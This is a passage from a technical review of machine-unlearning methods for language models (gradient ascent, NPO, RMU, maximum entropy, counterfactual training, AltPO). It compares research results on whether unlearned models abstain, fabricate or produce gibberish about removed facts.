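where H is the entropy, so lowering the loss means raising the entropy. The loss can't fall below zero, whereas gradient ascent can go on lowering its loss until the model breaks down. The usual retain loss completes the objective.

A model that spreads probability evenly over all its tokens, say 32,000 of them, prints a jumble of word fragments that nobody will mistake for a date, whereas one that spreads it evenly over 365 birthdays prints a plausible wrong date. The method therefore departs from the retrained baseline on purpose.

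Yuan and colleagues also tried it on real people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget 20 individuals it had memorized well, with 20 others as the retain set and 20 more to test what knowledge remained.

| Method | Utility on other people | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.90 | 7.4% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.0% |
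| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 0.93 | 48.5% |

All three methods used the same kind of retain loss. Negative preference optimisation is a gentler form of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. Maximum entropy clearly did the least damage, though it still lowered the average over five general tests from 56.6 to 52.9 per cent. It also kept working when the researchers removed TOFU's authors in successive batches until only a tenth remained.

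Forget efficacy is one minus the average of five measures of how closely the output matches the right answer or favours it over wrong ones. A fluent falsehood and a row of symbols can both score well, so 0.93 shows that the right answers are mostly gone but doesn't show whether the model still fabricates. Better evidence about fabrication comes from *BLADE* (2026), a later method with a related entropy loss, which sometimes produces non-linguistic tokens where other methods produce coherent falsehoods. The paper argues that obviously uninformative output is safer than a plausible error, and that software could easily replace it with "I don't know". Yuan and colleagues have a separate method that trains refusals directly.

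### How a model comes to decline

Chat models that abstain seem to rely partly on whether they recognise the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this recognition inside Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

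They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into a few active features that researchers can often interpret. At the last token of a name, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The misspelled name "Michael Joordan" activated the feature for unknown entities, while the correct spelling activated the one for known entities. The same two features distinguished known from unknown entities of all four kinds.

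The researchers tested whether these features affect the answers by changing their strength while the chat version of the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100 per cent. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

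The features came from the base model, before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training taught the model to decline by reusing its existing ability to recognise names. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which makes it harder to recall any facts stored about that name.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that a circuit that is on by default makes the model state that it lacks the information to answer. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities switch that circuit off. With the made-up name Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays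 chess.

The same error can happen without any tampering. If a model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the familiar name can still suppress the refusal, and the model then makes something up. Models can also wrongly treat a name as familiar. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14 to 20 per cent of invented names.

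### A familiar name with the facts removed

These findings suggest that if an unlearning method erases the facts about a person but leaves the name familiar, the name will still suppress refusal, and the model should fabricate more than one that was never trained on data about that person. This is an inference, since neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Anthropic examined unlearned models.

Some evidence suggests that names do stay familiar. *ShadowBench* (2026) tracked a model while it unlearned Elon Musk. The overlap between its answers and the original ones fell sharply after one pass through the forget set, but the model kept identifying Musk from indirect questions until its general abilities were breaking down. Musk is an extreme case because he appears in a very large number of training documents.

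Other work makes it less likely that a second mechanism would detect the missing facts. In the Polish models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* found an internal signal that marks unfamiliar entities but not missing facts about familiar ones. The paper warns against using it to detect hallucinations about people the model recognises. Ferrando and colleagues did find a feature in a Gemma chat model that helps predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be right. But given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the feature ranks them correctly only about 73 per cent of the time.

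Refusal training also works poorly on familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors unrelated to what a model has learned about a subject from errors that draw on real associations, such as giving a politician's birthplace as the city that later elected them. Models trained to refuse on 1,000 questions that produced unrelated errors refused only 28 per cent of those that produced associated errors. Training on the associated kind raised this only to 33 per cent. An unlearned model that still links a name to a profession and a town would be prone to associated errors. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) reports that some unlearning methods replace removed content with similar but incorrect alternatives, though that doesn't show that name recognition is the cause.

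The prediction could fail for some methods. Feature randomisation might destroy the features that mark a name as familiar along with the facts about it, and refusal training can directly train the model to output "I don't know" in response to the name.

The risk of fabrication also depends on how familiar the name was before unlearning. If Ilse appears in one newsletter, an ordinary model may never have learned to recognise her name, so after unlearning there would be little recognition to prompt a made-up answer. The risk should be greater for a former mayor who appears in hundreds of newspaper articles and has had the personal ones removed. Private training could also produce a model that recognises the mayor's name but doesn't know the birthday, if the name recurs in hundreds of records and the birthday appears in only one.

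TOFU would allow a direct test. During fine-tuning, the model goes through 20 questions about each author five times, and nearly all of them include the author's name. It therefore has close to 100 chances to learn each name before unlearning, while the retrained baseline has none for the forgotten authors. Researchers could measure the known-entity feature for those authors in the unlearned and retrained models, train both to abstain in the same way, and count their fabrications. If the prediction is right, the unlearned model should have the stronger feature and fabricate more.

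A developer could add a filter that makes the model abstain on unfamiliar names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes the model abstain more often about people in the long tail. The filter would protect Ilse if her name is unfamiliar, but it would miss the mayor. It would also make the model withhold things it does know about other obscure people.

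### Half-learned facts

Models often know a fact only partly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) graded how well Google's PaLM 2-S knew the answers to a large set of factual questions. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They then fine-tuned the model on a representative mix of questions and tested it on new ones.

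| Grade | Definition | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, samples sometimes right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 1.8% |

The model has some trace of weakly known facts but still gets about 86 per cent of questions about them wrong. Incomplete unlearning could leave a fact weakly known. For example, if suppression cuts the probability of the true date, "9 March", from 95 to 10 per cent and "10 March" ends up at 12 per cent, the model's top answer is a fabrication, but one sample in ten still reveals the true date. Noise in private training might have the same effect on a fact that appears in several records, but too few for the model to learn it well.

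Gekhman and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when fine-tuning teaches facts the model didn't have. Unknown facts took much longer to learn than known ones, and they did little harm until the model had learned them. After that, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. If half the examples are known and half unknown, accuracy is about 40.6 per cent when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4 per cent when it has learned everything. In the worst case, with only unknown examples and 50 passes through them, accuracy on highly known facts fell to 55.8 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent when training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't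 in the fine-tuning set.

TOFU's models are in much the same position. The fictitious authors in its data are all unknown to the models before fine-tuning, and by the end Llama-2-7B reproduces the answers about them almost word for word. This is another reason to expect TOFU's baseline to fabricate more than a typical chat model.

DP-SGD, however, makes it hard for a model to learn new facts at all, so private fine-tuning might avoid this harm. The private versions of GPT-J kept their accuracy on old Wikipedia articles, but so did the non-private version, so that experiment doesn't show whether private fine-tuning helps.

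Abstention turned out to be a good remedy. Gekhman and colleagues took the half-and-half set and replaced the answers to its unknown questions with "I don't know". The rates below follow from their figures for coverage and accuracy:

| Fine-tuning set | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
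| "I don't know" for unknowns, stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" for unknowns, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the change reduced wrong answers by about 35 points and right answers by about 7 points. The model had learned to abstain on new questions as well as those it had trained on. These results come from a single model and short factual questions.

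*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked small models from the start of training on artificial biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. They then reached a plateau, where they had learned nothing about any individual, before they began to learn who was born where. During the plateau, their predictions about people outside the training data matched the overall statistics and so were well calibrated. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they became overconfident about people they had never seen, though less confident than about those they had.

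A retrained baseline that has learned many other people's birthdays would therefore probably favour some wrong date for Ilse rather than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Software that checks the model's confidence would miss some of these errors.

Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on new people. Knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, but the attention patterns that the models use to look up facts by name hardly changed. This resembles a model that still recognizes a name after the facts about that person have been removed.

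Private training could in principle keep a model on the plateau, where its uncertainty about individuals matches how little it has learned about them. But the plateau is shorter when the training data mentions some people frequently, and VaultGemma has evidently learned some individual facts, since it answers some trivia questions correctly. If larger models trained on ordinary text behave like these small ones, a private model that has learned the birthdays of celebrities would also be overconfident about Ilse's.

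## What do unlearned models say about the removed content?

Unlike a baseline retrained without the removed content, an unlearned model has seen that content and is then trained away from it. Its later output depends on the kind of unlearning training and how long it lasts. In the experiments so far, light unlearning often leaves a mix of correct answers and fluent false ones, while heavy unlearning can reduce the model to repeating a single word.

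### Gradient ascent

The simplest suppression method, gradient ascent, takes the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set and raises it:

loss = −log π(y | x), parameters ← parameters + η · (gradient of the loss)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the original answer y when asked question x, and η is the step size. The loss has no upper limit, so training can always raise it further. It is 6.9 when the answer has a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 at one in a million.

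A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. At a single position in the text, one step of gradient ascent changes the scores in two ways:

- The score of the original token falls in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability.
- The score of every other token rises in proportion to that token's own probability.

Suppose each date is one token and the model gives "9 March" a probability of 90 per cent for Ilse's birthday, "10 March" 6 per cent and "12 May" 3 per cent. "10 March" then rises twice as fast as "12 May" and soon becomes the top answer, at which point the model fabricates. If training continues, "10 March" keeps pulling ahead of the other dates until it has almost all the probability.

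In a real model, all questions share the same parameters, so the token that becomes most likely may not be a date. Raising the score of one irrelevant word for every question makes all the forget-set answers less likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports an extreme case in which, after gradient ascent, a model responded "always always always" to questions about forgotten authors, retained authors, real authors and world facts. Its probability and word-overlap scores fell to zero, which looks like perfect unlearning on the forget set.

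### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning and minimises

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

π₀ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer, and β is a number that the developer chooses. Differentiating the loss gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

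w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and NPO acts just like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, w shrinks towards zero, which slows the unlearning, but this can happen very late. At β = 0.1, w is still 0.67 when the answer is a thousand times less likely than it was at the start, and it reaches 0.01 only when the answer is about 10²³ times less likely. If r covers the whole answer, a 20-token answer reaches that point once each token is about 14 times less likely, while a one-token answer practically never reaches it.

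NPO's loss is bounded, because it approaches zero as the answer becomes less likely. Gu and colleagues mistakenly argue in an appendix that it is as unbounded as gradient ascent's loss, although their own formula has this limit. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes a loss of the same form as bounded.

Even so, the damage that Gu and colleagues measured is real. Their original model answered 1,591 general questions correctly, and the NPO version answered 53. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 99 per cent to zero. The models produced by three other suppression methods also got exactly 53 questions right, which suggests that all four models were giving nearly the same output to every question. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, did much less damage, and its model answered 1,332 questions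 correctly.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection (RMU) is the best-known form of feature randomisation. It doesn't act on the answer's probability at all. As a language model reads a text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU picks a layer and a random direction u, then trains the model to minimise

loss = average over the tokens of a forget-set text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

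M(t) is the activation vector for token t at that layer, and c sets the length of the target vector. Every token of the text gets the same meaningless target, so the later layers receive little usable information about the subject. The model can still write fluent sentences. A retain loss protects its handling of other text.

When Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks, the NPO model produced repeated, abnormal tokens, while the RMU model made up a description. The RMU model still performed well on the general questions, answering 1,597 correctly, so a user would have no sign from the model that the description was false.

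### Nine methods on hazardous biology

Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods: five suppression methods, three that randomise features and one that trains refusals. They used Zephyr-7B and an eight-billion-parameter model, which the paper calls Llama 3 in some places and Qwen 3 in another. The content to forget came from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

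They put about 1,200 questions to each model as free-form questions and measured the rejection rate, the share on which it declined or said that it was unsure. If a model declined, they asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. The results for Zephyr were:

| Model | Rejection rate | Still declining after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
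| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.58% | 3.10% |

BLUR is a variant of RMU that tries to keep the forget and retain losses from conflicting. The maximum-entropy method is from Yuan and colleagues. The eight-billion-parameter model's rejection rate fell from 5.92 per cent before unlearning to between 0 and 0.21 per cent after each of four suppression methods. Suppression and feature randomisation did poorly even when the prompt told the model to refuse if it was not confident.

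The smallest of these numbers are too small to compare. RMU's 1.36 per cent is about 16 questions, and its 0.19 per cent is about two. The program that identified refusals looked for phrases such as "I don't know" and single words such as "unknown" and "unclear", which can also occur in a confident answer about biology. The program wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the non-refusals when checked against a language model's verdicts on 4,000 responses, so a model that never refused could show a rejection rate of around 2 per cent. The figures for RMU and the original Zephyr are consistent with no refusals, and only BLUR's is clearly higher.

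### Picking the last option

The same suppression methods at first seemed to do very well on multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to each question about the removed biology. The eight-billion-parameter model chose it 12 per cent of the time before unlearning and 71 per cent after unlearning with NPO.

They then replaced the fifth option's text with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". A model that picks the option because it doesn't know the answer should stop picking it. In a second control, they shuffled the options so that the special one could appear anywhere from A to E.

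| Method | "I don't know", always last | Irrelevant sentence, always last | "I don't know", shuffled | Irrelevant sentence, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 12.1% | 2.4% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| NPO | 71.0% | 71.1% | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| SimNPO | 57.2% | 57.2% | 20.8% | 19.9% |
| Gradient difference | 0.9% | 0.8% | 19.7% | 17.9% |

The first two columns of figures are for the eight-billion-parameter model. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss.

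The NPO and SimNPO models chose the last option equally often whether it was "I don't know" or an irrelevant sentence about the weather. When the options were shuffled, they chose whichever of the two was included about 20 per cent of the time, as expected from random guessing. The original model chose "I don't know" several times as often as the weather sentence, so the meaning of the option did affect its choices. RMU also came close to random choice in the shuffled test, choosing "I don't know" 18.3 per cent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 15.5 per cent.

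Gu and colleagues describe suppression methods as favouring the last option, but gradient difference almost never chose it on this model. The preference seems to depend on incidental formatting details. Gu and colleagues also tested seven prompt formats that differed in details such as line breaks, capital letters and option labels. For one NPO variant, the average rate of choosing "I don't know" was 57.14 per cent, with a standard deviation of 49.49. A model would produce exactly these figures if it chose that answer on every question in four of the formats and never in the other three.

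### Near-certainty about an irrelevant token

In a multiple-choice test, the first token a model writes usually determines its answer. Gu and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's probabilities for that token, H = −Σ p · log p. The effective vocabulary, e^H, is 5 when the probability is split evenly among the five options and about 1.06 when one option has 99 per cent and another has 1 per cent.

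Entropy was extremely low after gradient ascent and NPO. These models gave very high scores to a few tokens, many of them rare or irrelevant to the question, while the RMU model's scores were spread out much like the original model's. Low entropy is expected from gradient ascent, since each step widens the lead of whichever alternative is already ahead.

Software that makes a model abstain when its top probability is below 90 per cent would therefore let these answers through.

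### What the other answers contain

Gu and colleagues show that unlearned models seldom decline to answer, but don't count false statements. The answers these models do give may be false, correct, vague or incoherent, so a rejection rate of 1 per cent doesn't mean that a model fabricates 99 per cent of the time. The original Zephyr also declined less than 2 per cent of the time, and it answered 65 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

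The same problem affects the study by Chen and colleagues, who worked with models that take images as well as text. They scored how well a model acknowledges that it lacks information about invented people, with a maximum score of 5. NPO scored 0.18 on one model, but many of the answers that earned this low score were probably correct rather than fabricated, because the model had hardly forgotten anything. It picked the right answer to 48.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the supposedly forgotten people, compared with 49.2 per cent before unlearning.

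Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, come closest to a direct count. They tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on a version of the TOFU benchmark with invented authors. A language model sorted each answer into one of four groups: it leaked the removed fact, gave a different fact, declined or was incoherent. A second language model agreed on 94 of 100 answers. The published rates imply these counts for 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors:

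| Model and method | Leaked | Fabricated | Declined | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 359 | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama, ascent with a drift penalty | 308 | 85 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama, R²MU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 219 | 172 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 197 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen, ascent with a drift penalty | 78 | 135 | 37 | 150 |
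| Qwen, R²MU | 4 | 26 | 11 | 359 |

The drift penalty discourages large changes to the model's original predictions. R²MU adapts RMU to reasoning models by also scrambling the activations behind their written reasoning.

On the Llama model, gradient ascent had a rejection rate of 0.25 per cent, but 81 per cent of its answers still leaked the removed fact. Answers that no longer leaked the fact were nearly always fabrications. In the first five suppression runs, excluding the drift penalty on Qwen, the figure was 568 of 593, or 96 per cent.

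These counts probably understate fabrication, because the judge classed an answer as a leak if any part of it matched the removed fact, even if the rest was false. They also lack a retrained baseline. Yuan and colleagues' retrained baseline fabricated 74 per cent of its answers about forgotten authors, but they used a different model and a different judge, so the comparison with 96 per cent is loose. Still, there is little sign here that suppression makes a model more likely to admit ignorance than retraining does.

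R²MU nearly always left the model unable to finish its reasoning. One response repeated a full stop about a thousand times. So scrambling a model's features doesn't always produce the fluent falsehoods that Gu and colleagues saw with RMU.

### From fluent falsehood to gibberish

Gradient ascent produced fluent answers in Maccoby and Wang's tests and gibberish in other tests. The strength of the training probably explains much of the difference. Maccoby and Wang applied the suppression losses only to the written reasoning and used the model from the last training round at which its general usefulness was still above a fixed level. Gu and colleagues downloaded finished NPO and gradient-difference models whose general knowledge had collapsed.

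*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* varies the strength directly, though with a different method. That method, attention shifting, reduces how much a model attends to the words that carry a fact, such as the "hairdresser" in a sentence about somebody's father. A setting λ controls the reduction, and λ = 0.99 removes 99 per cent of the attention. GPT-4 judged how often the model fabricated about invented authors it was supposed to forget:

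| Suppression strength λ | Fall in word overlap with the right answer | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 69% | 62% |
| 0.60 | 87% | 61% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0% |

Fabrication stayed near 60 per cent across most suppression strengths and disappeared only when suppression was almost total. The paper attributes this to partial suppression leaving the model without a clear focus, so it fills the gap with something plausible. At full strength, too little was left to build an answer from. Even then, fabrication rose back to between 5 and 7 per cent when the researchers reworded the questions or added noise to them.

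The paper counts the zero as a success, and one of the answers behind it sounds like an admission of ignorance. When asked where the invented author Evelyn Desmet was born, the model answered "Nobody knows." But it answered other questions with "blank." or just "nobody." The gradient-ascent and NPO models in the same experiments also kept writing "nobody" and "everybody", often in nonsense such as a claim that nobody knows the secrets better than Desmet. "Nobody knows" may therefore be a string the model tends to produce that happens to resemble abstention, much as the last option did in the multiple-choice tests. The answer is also literally false, because the correct birthplace, Brussels, was in the training data.

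Other answers to the question about Desmet failed in different ways depending on the method. Gradient ascent with a retain loss gave a garbled phrase about a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth, which may be a trace of the dystopian fiction she supposedly writes. A method that penalises the original tokens and promotes likely substitutes called her a Belgian author, which reveals half the answer. ULD, which trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its scores from the main model's, gave her birthplace as London. Only the London answer is a fabrication that a reader would accept without hesitation.

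### Leftover knowledge in linked facts

Removing a fact from a model doesn't remove the other facts that imply it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of leftover knowledge in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They give the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that Mount Fuji has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer that it is a volcano.

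1. Write the target fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Mount Fuji – is a – volcano".
2. Use a public database such as Wikidata to find related entities and relations, and turn them into candidate facts that start from the subject.
3. Ask the unlearned model whether each candidate is true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and calibrate the resulting probabilities.
4. Keep a candidate if the model chooses "Yes" and the entropy of the three probabilities is at most 1 bit.
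5. Repeat from the new entities, up to a fixed number of links.
6. Give the surviving facts and their confidence scores to a strong language model, which judges how easily someone could infer the target.

For example, probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent have an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the candidate stays. At 70, 15 and 15 per cent the entropy is 1.18 bits, and the candidate drops out. The target counts as unlearned only if the final inference score is below a chosen limit.

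Wei and colleagues found that a target that had apparently disappeared could often be recovered through linked facts, and that even facts the model held with low confidence could help. They conclude that the usual tests, which cover only the target, overestimate how well unlearning works. Their language-model judge's ratings closely matched those of human experts. Having models choose among three options may be a weakness, because models damaged by suppression may choose by position.

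Their study doesn't count fabrications, but linked facts can also lead a model to fabricate. If a model guesses a former mayor's removed birthplace from the mayor's school and first job, it either undoes the unlearning by guessing correctly or produces a falsehood that fits everything else on record. Ilse is better protected because no linked fact implies 9 March.

Suppressing a fact too strongly can also leave it recoverable. Chen and colleagues point out that if training pushes the right answer to the bottom of the model's ranking, someone who knows this can recover it by picking the lowest-ranked option. They call this anti-knowledge and argue that a forgotten answer should be no easier to find than any other.

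### How far this applies to people like Ilse

Very little of this evidence concerns real facts that appear once in the training data. Gu and colleagues used biology that many documents cover. Yuan and colleagues chose real people whom the model had memorised well, and *ShadowBench* used Elon Musk. Nobody has heard of the invented authors, but the models in these tests had been trained on them thoroughly. Maccoby and Wang's Qwen model was trained on most of the names about 200 times before any were unlearned.

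*PhantomBench* (2026) offers some support for using invented subjects. It finds that language models behave similarly when asked about concepts that don't exist and about rare real ones, and it cites earlier work showing that models fabricate more about a concept the less often it appears in their training data. But the models were never trained on its subjects, so its results are a better guide to how a retrained baseline would behave than to how a model would behave after learning about a person and then undergoing unlearning.

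Krishnan and colleagues' finding that rare facts are easier to remove may matter more. If a short run of gradient ascent is enough to displace "9 March", the developer can stop long before the model breaks down. The rest of the model then stays intact and fluent, and the most likely replacement for the lost date is another date. Removing Ilse's birthday by suppression alone could therefore produce fewer broken answers than removing hazardous biology, but more believable false ones. Nobody has yet tested this on real singleton facts.

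## Does training on invented replacements spread fabrication?

Replacement training, usually called counterfactual tuning, deliberately teaches a model false answers, which suppression produces only as a side effect. The developer invents a birthday for Ilse, such as "21 August", and trains the model to give it. The model therefore fabricates about the removed subject whenever the method works, and the open question is whether it also fabricates about other subjects. The broadest comparison of methods so far found worse scores on unrelated subjects, though it isn't entirely clear what those scores measure.

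### Forgetting Harry Potter

The approach goes back to *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Meta's Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels. They wanted to train it on the predictions of a model that had never been trained on the books, but no such model existed, so they approximated one.

1. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books and proposed a generic substitute for each, such as "Jon" for Harry and "Skyball" for Quidditch.
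2. The original model read the text with the substitutes in place, and the researchers recorded its scores for each next token.
3. They trained another copy of the model further on the books, and lowered the score of any token that this copy favoured more strongly.
4. They fine-tuned the original model to make the resulting generic predictions when it read the unaltered text.

When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model described him as a British actor, writer and director. It listed a talking cat and a dragon as his best friends. Its scores fell on six of seven general benchmarks, but by less than three points each.

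The model retained some knowledge of the books after unlearning. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that it still gave correct facts about them when questioned in Russian. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that, in English, the released model attributed one of the novels to a "Chris Moriarty" and denied that the series existed.

### Averaging over twenty strangers

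Replacement training doesn't have to cause fabrication. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, counted invented facts about the removed person as a failure. To remove a real person from Llama-2-7B, they substituted the names of 20 obscure people in turn, averaged the model's predictions and trained it on the average. In more than 90 per cent of its answers to questions about the removed people, the resulting model indicated that the information was unavailable. A model trained with only one substitute name fabricated more.

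They explain that averaging flattens the predictions until responses like "I don't know" emerge. For example, if each of the 20 names leads the model to give a different birth year a probability of 60 per cent and "an unknown date" 5 per cent, each year averages only about 3 per cent across the names. "An unknown date" still averages 5 per cent, so it becomes the most likely answer.

The abstaining model was less like the retrained baseline. For the invented authors in TOFU, using one substitute name matched the baseline better than using 20, because the baseline's predictions are more sharply peaked.

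### Alternate preference optimisation

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, kept the invented answers. Their method, AltPO, has the model write five plausible false answers to each forget-set question. For the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the TOFU author whose father is a civil engineer, these included a florist and a chef, and a dentist and a financial advisor. Training then minimises

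loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (r_true / r_false)^β) + w · (retain loss)

Here r_true is the true answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, r_false is the same ratio for an invented answer, and w sets the weight of the retain loss. Without r_false, the first term would be the NPO loss, which falls only when the true answer becomes less likely. AltPO's loss also falls when an invented answer becomes more likely, so training shifts probability from the true answer toward invented ones.

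Training on the invented answers and making the true ones less likely both matter. When Mekala and colleagues did only the first, TOFU's statistical test still easily distinguished the model from the retrained baseline.

The main argument for the method is that its output stays fluent. After the removal of 20 authors, a language model judged 86 per cent of AltPO's answers sensible and consistent with the question, compared with 20 per cent for NPO and 65 per cent for preference training towards "I don't know". It did not check whether the answers were true. Mekala and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal is so unlike the model's usual answers that learning it requires more drastic changes to the parameters.

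A second argument concerns over-refusal, in which a model trained to decline some questions also declines harmless ones. Li, Chen and Ding (2026) make this argument for reasoning models in *CiPO*, and also object that scrambling a model's activations produces gibberish. They instead have the model write a false answer and then a chain of reasoning that leads to it.

Mekala and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misinformation. They train on several invented answers to keep the model from becoming overconfident in any one, and suggest that software could filter out low-confidence answers. The model's average probability for its responses about forgotten authors was 0.87 after training on one alternative, 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten, compared with 0.89 for the retrained baseline. AltPO therefore lowers the model's confidence in its false answers, but 0.78 is still high. They did not test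 a filter, and they leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" or hallucinate as a retrained one might.

### An early sign of spread

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao et al., 2024) is a benchmark for unlearning 200 famous people that supplies no text for a retain loss. Its main results are averages over 100 of these people, each removed separately. In one method, the model wrote invented descriptions of a person and was then trained to prefer them to its accurate ones. When this training could adjust all the parameters of Llama-3-8B, the model's score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 53.5 to 25.8, compared with 52.5 after gradient ascent. Jin and colleagues concluded that rewarding invention about one person encourages it elsewhere.

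The drop disappeared when training changed only a small set of added parameters, but the model then barely forgot its targets. A smaller model, Phi-3, forgot roughly half of what it knew about the targets with no fall in its trivia score, which started at only 15.1.

Mekala and colleagues reply that their retain loss keeps the model from inventing answers outside the forget set. In their own tests, AltPO preserved the model's overall score on retained authors, real authors and world facts.

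### Comparing the families

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared seven methods on the same 200 public figures, using Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A method can always forget more by doing more damage, so they measured damage per unit of forgetting:

retain cost = (fall in accuracy on the retain set) / (fall in accuracy on the forget set)

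| Method | Forget-set fall, Llama | Retain-set fall, Llama | Retain cost, Llama | Retain cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.455 | 0.128 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.572 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal, fine-tuning | 0.406 | 0.179 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Refusal, preference training | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Counterfactual, fine-tuning | 0.299 | 0.389 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Counterfactual, preference training | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
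| AltPO | 0.643 | 0.394 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Plain counterfactual fine-tuning destroyed more unrelated knowledge than targeted knowledge in both models. AltPO did much better, destroying only slightly more unrelated knowledge than preference training towards refusals did.

To look for fabrication on other subjects, Ye and colleagues used HaluEval, a general hallucination benchmark. They report a non-hallucination rate, where higher is better, and a second ratio:

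hallucination cost = (fall in the non-hallucination rate) / (fall in accuracy on the forget set)

| Method | Non-hallucination rate, Llama | Cost, Llama | Non-hallucination rate, Mistral | Cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.708 | – | 0.819 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.11 | 0.772 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.08 | 0.795 | 0.07 |
| Refusal, fine-tuning | 0.851 | −0.35 | 0.764 | 0.11 |
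| Refusal, preference training | 0.918 | −0.44 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| Counterfactual, fine-tuning | 0.382 | 1.09 | 0.706 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual, preference training | 0.449 | 0.47 | 0.335 | 0.97 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.566 | 0.49 |

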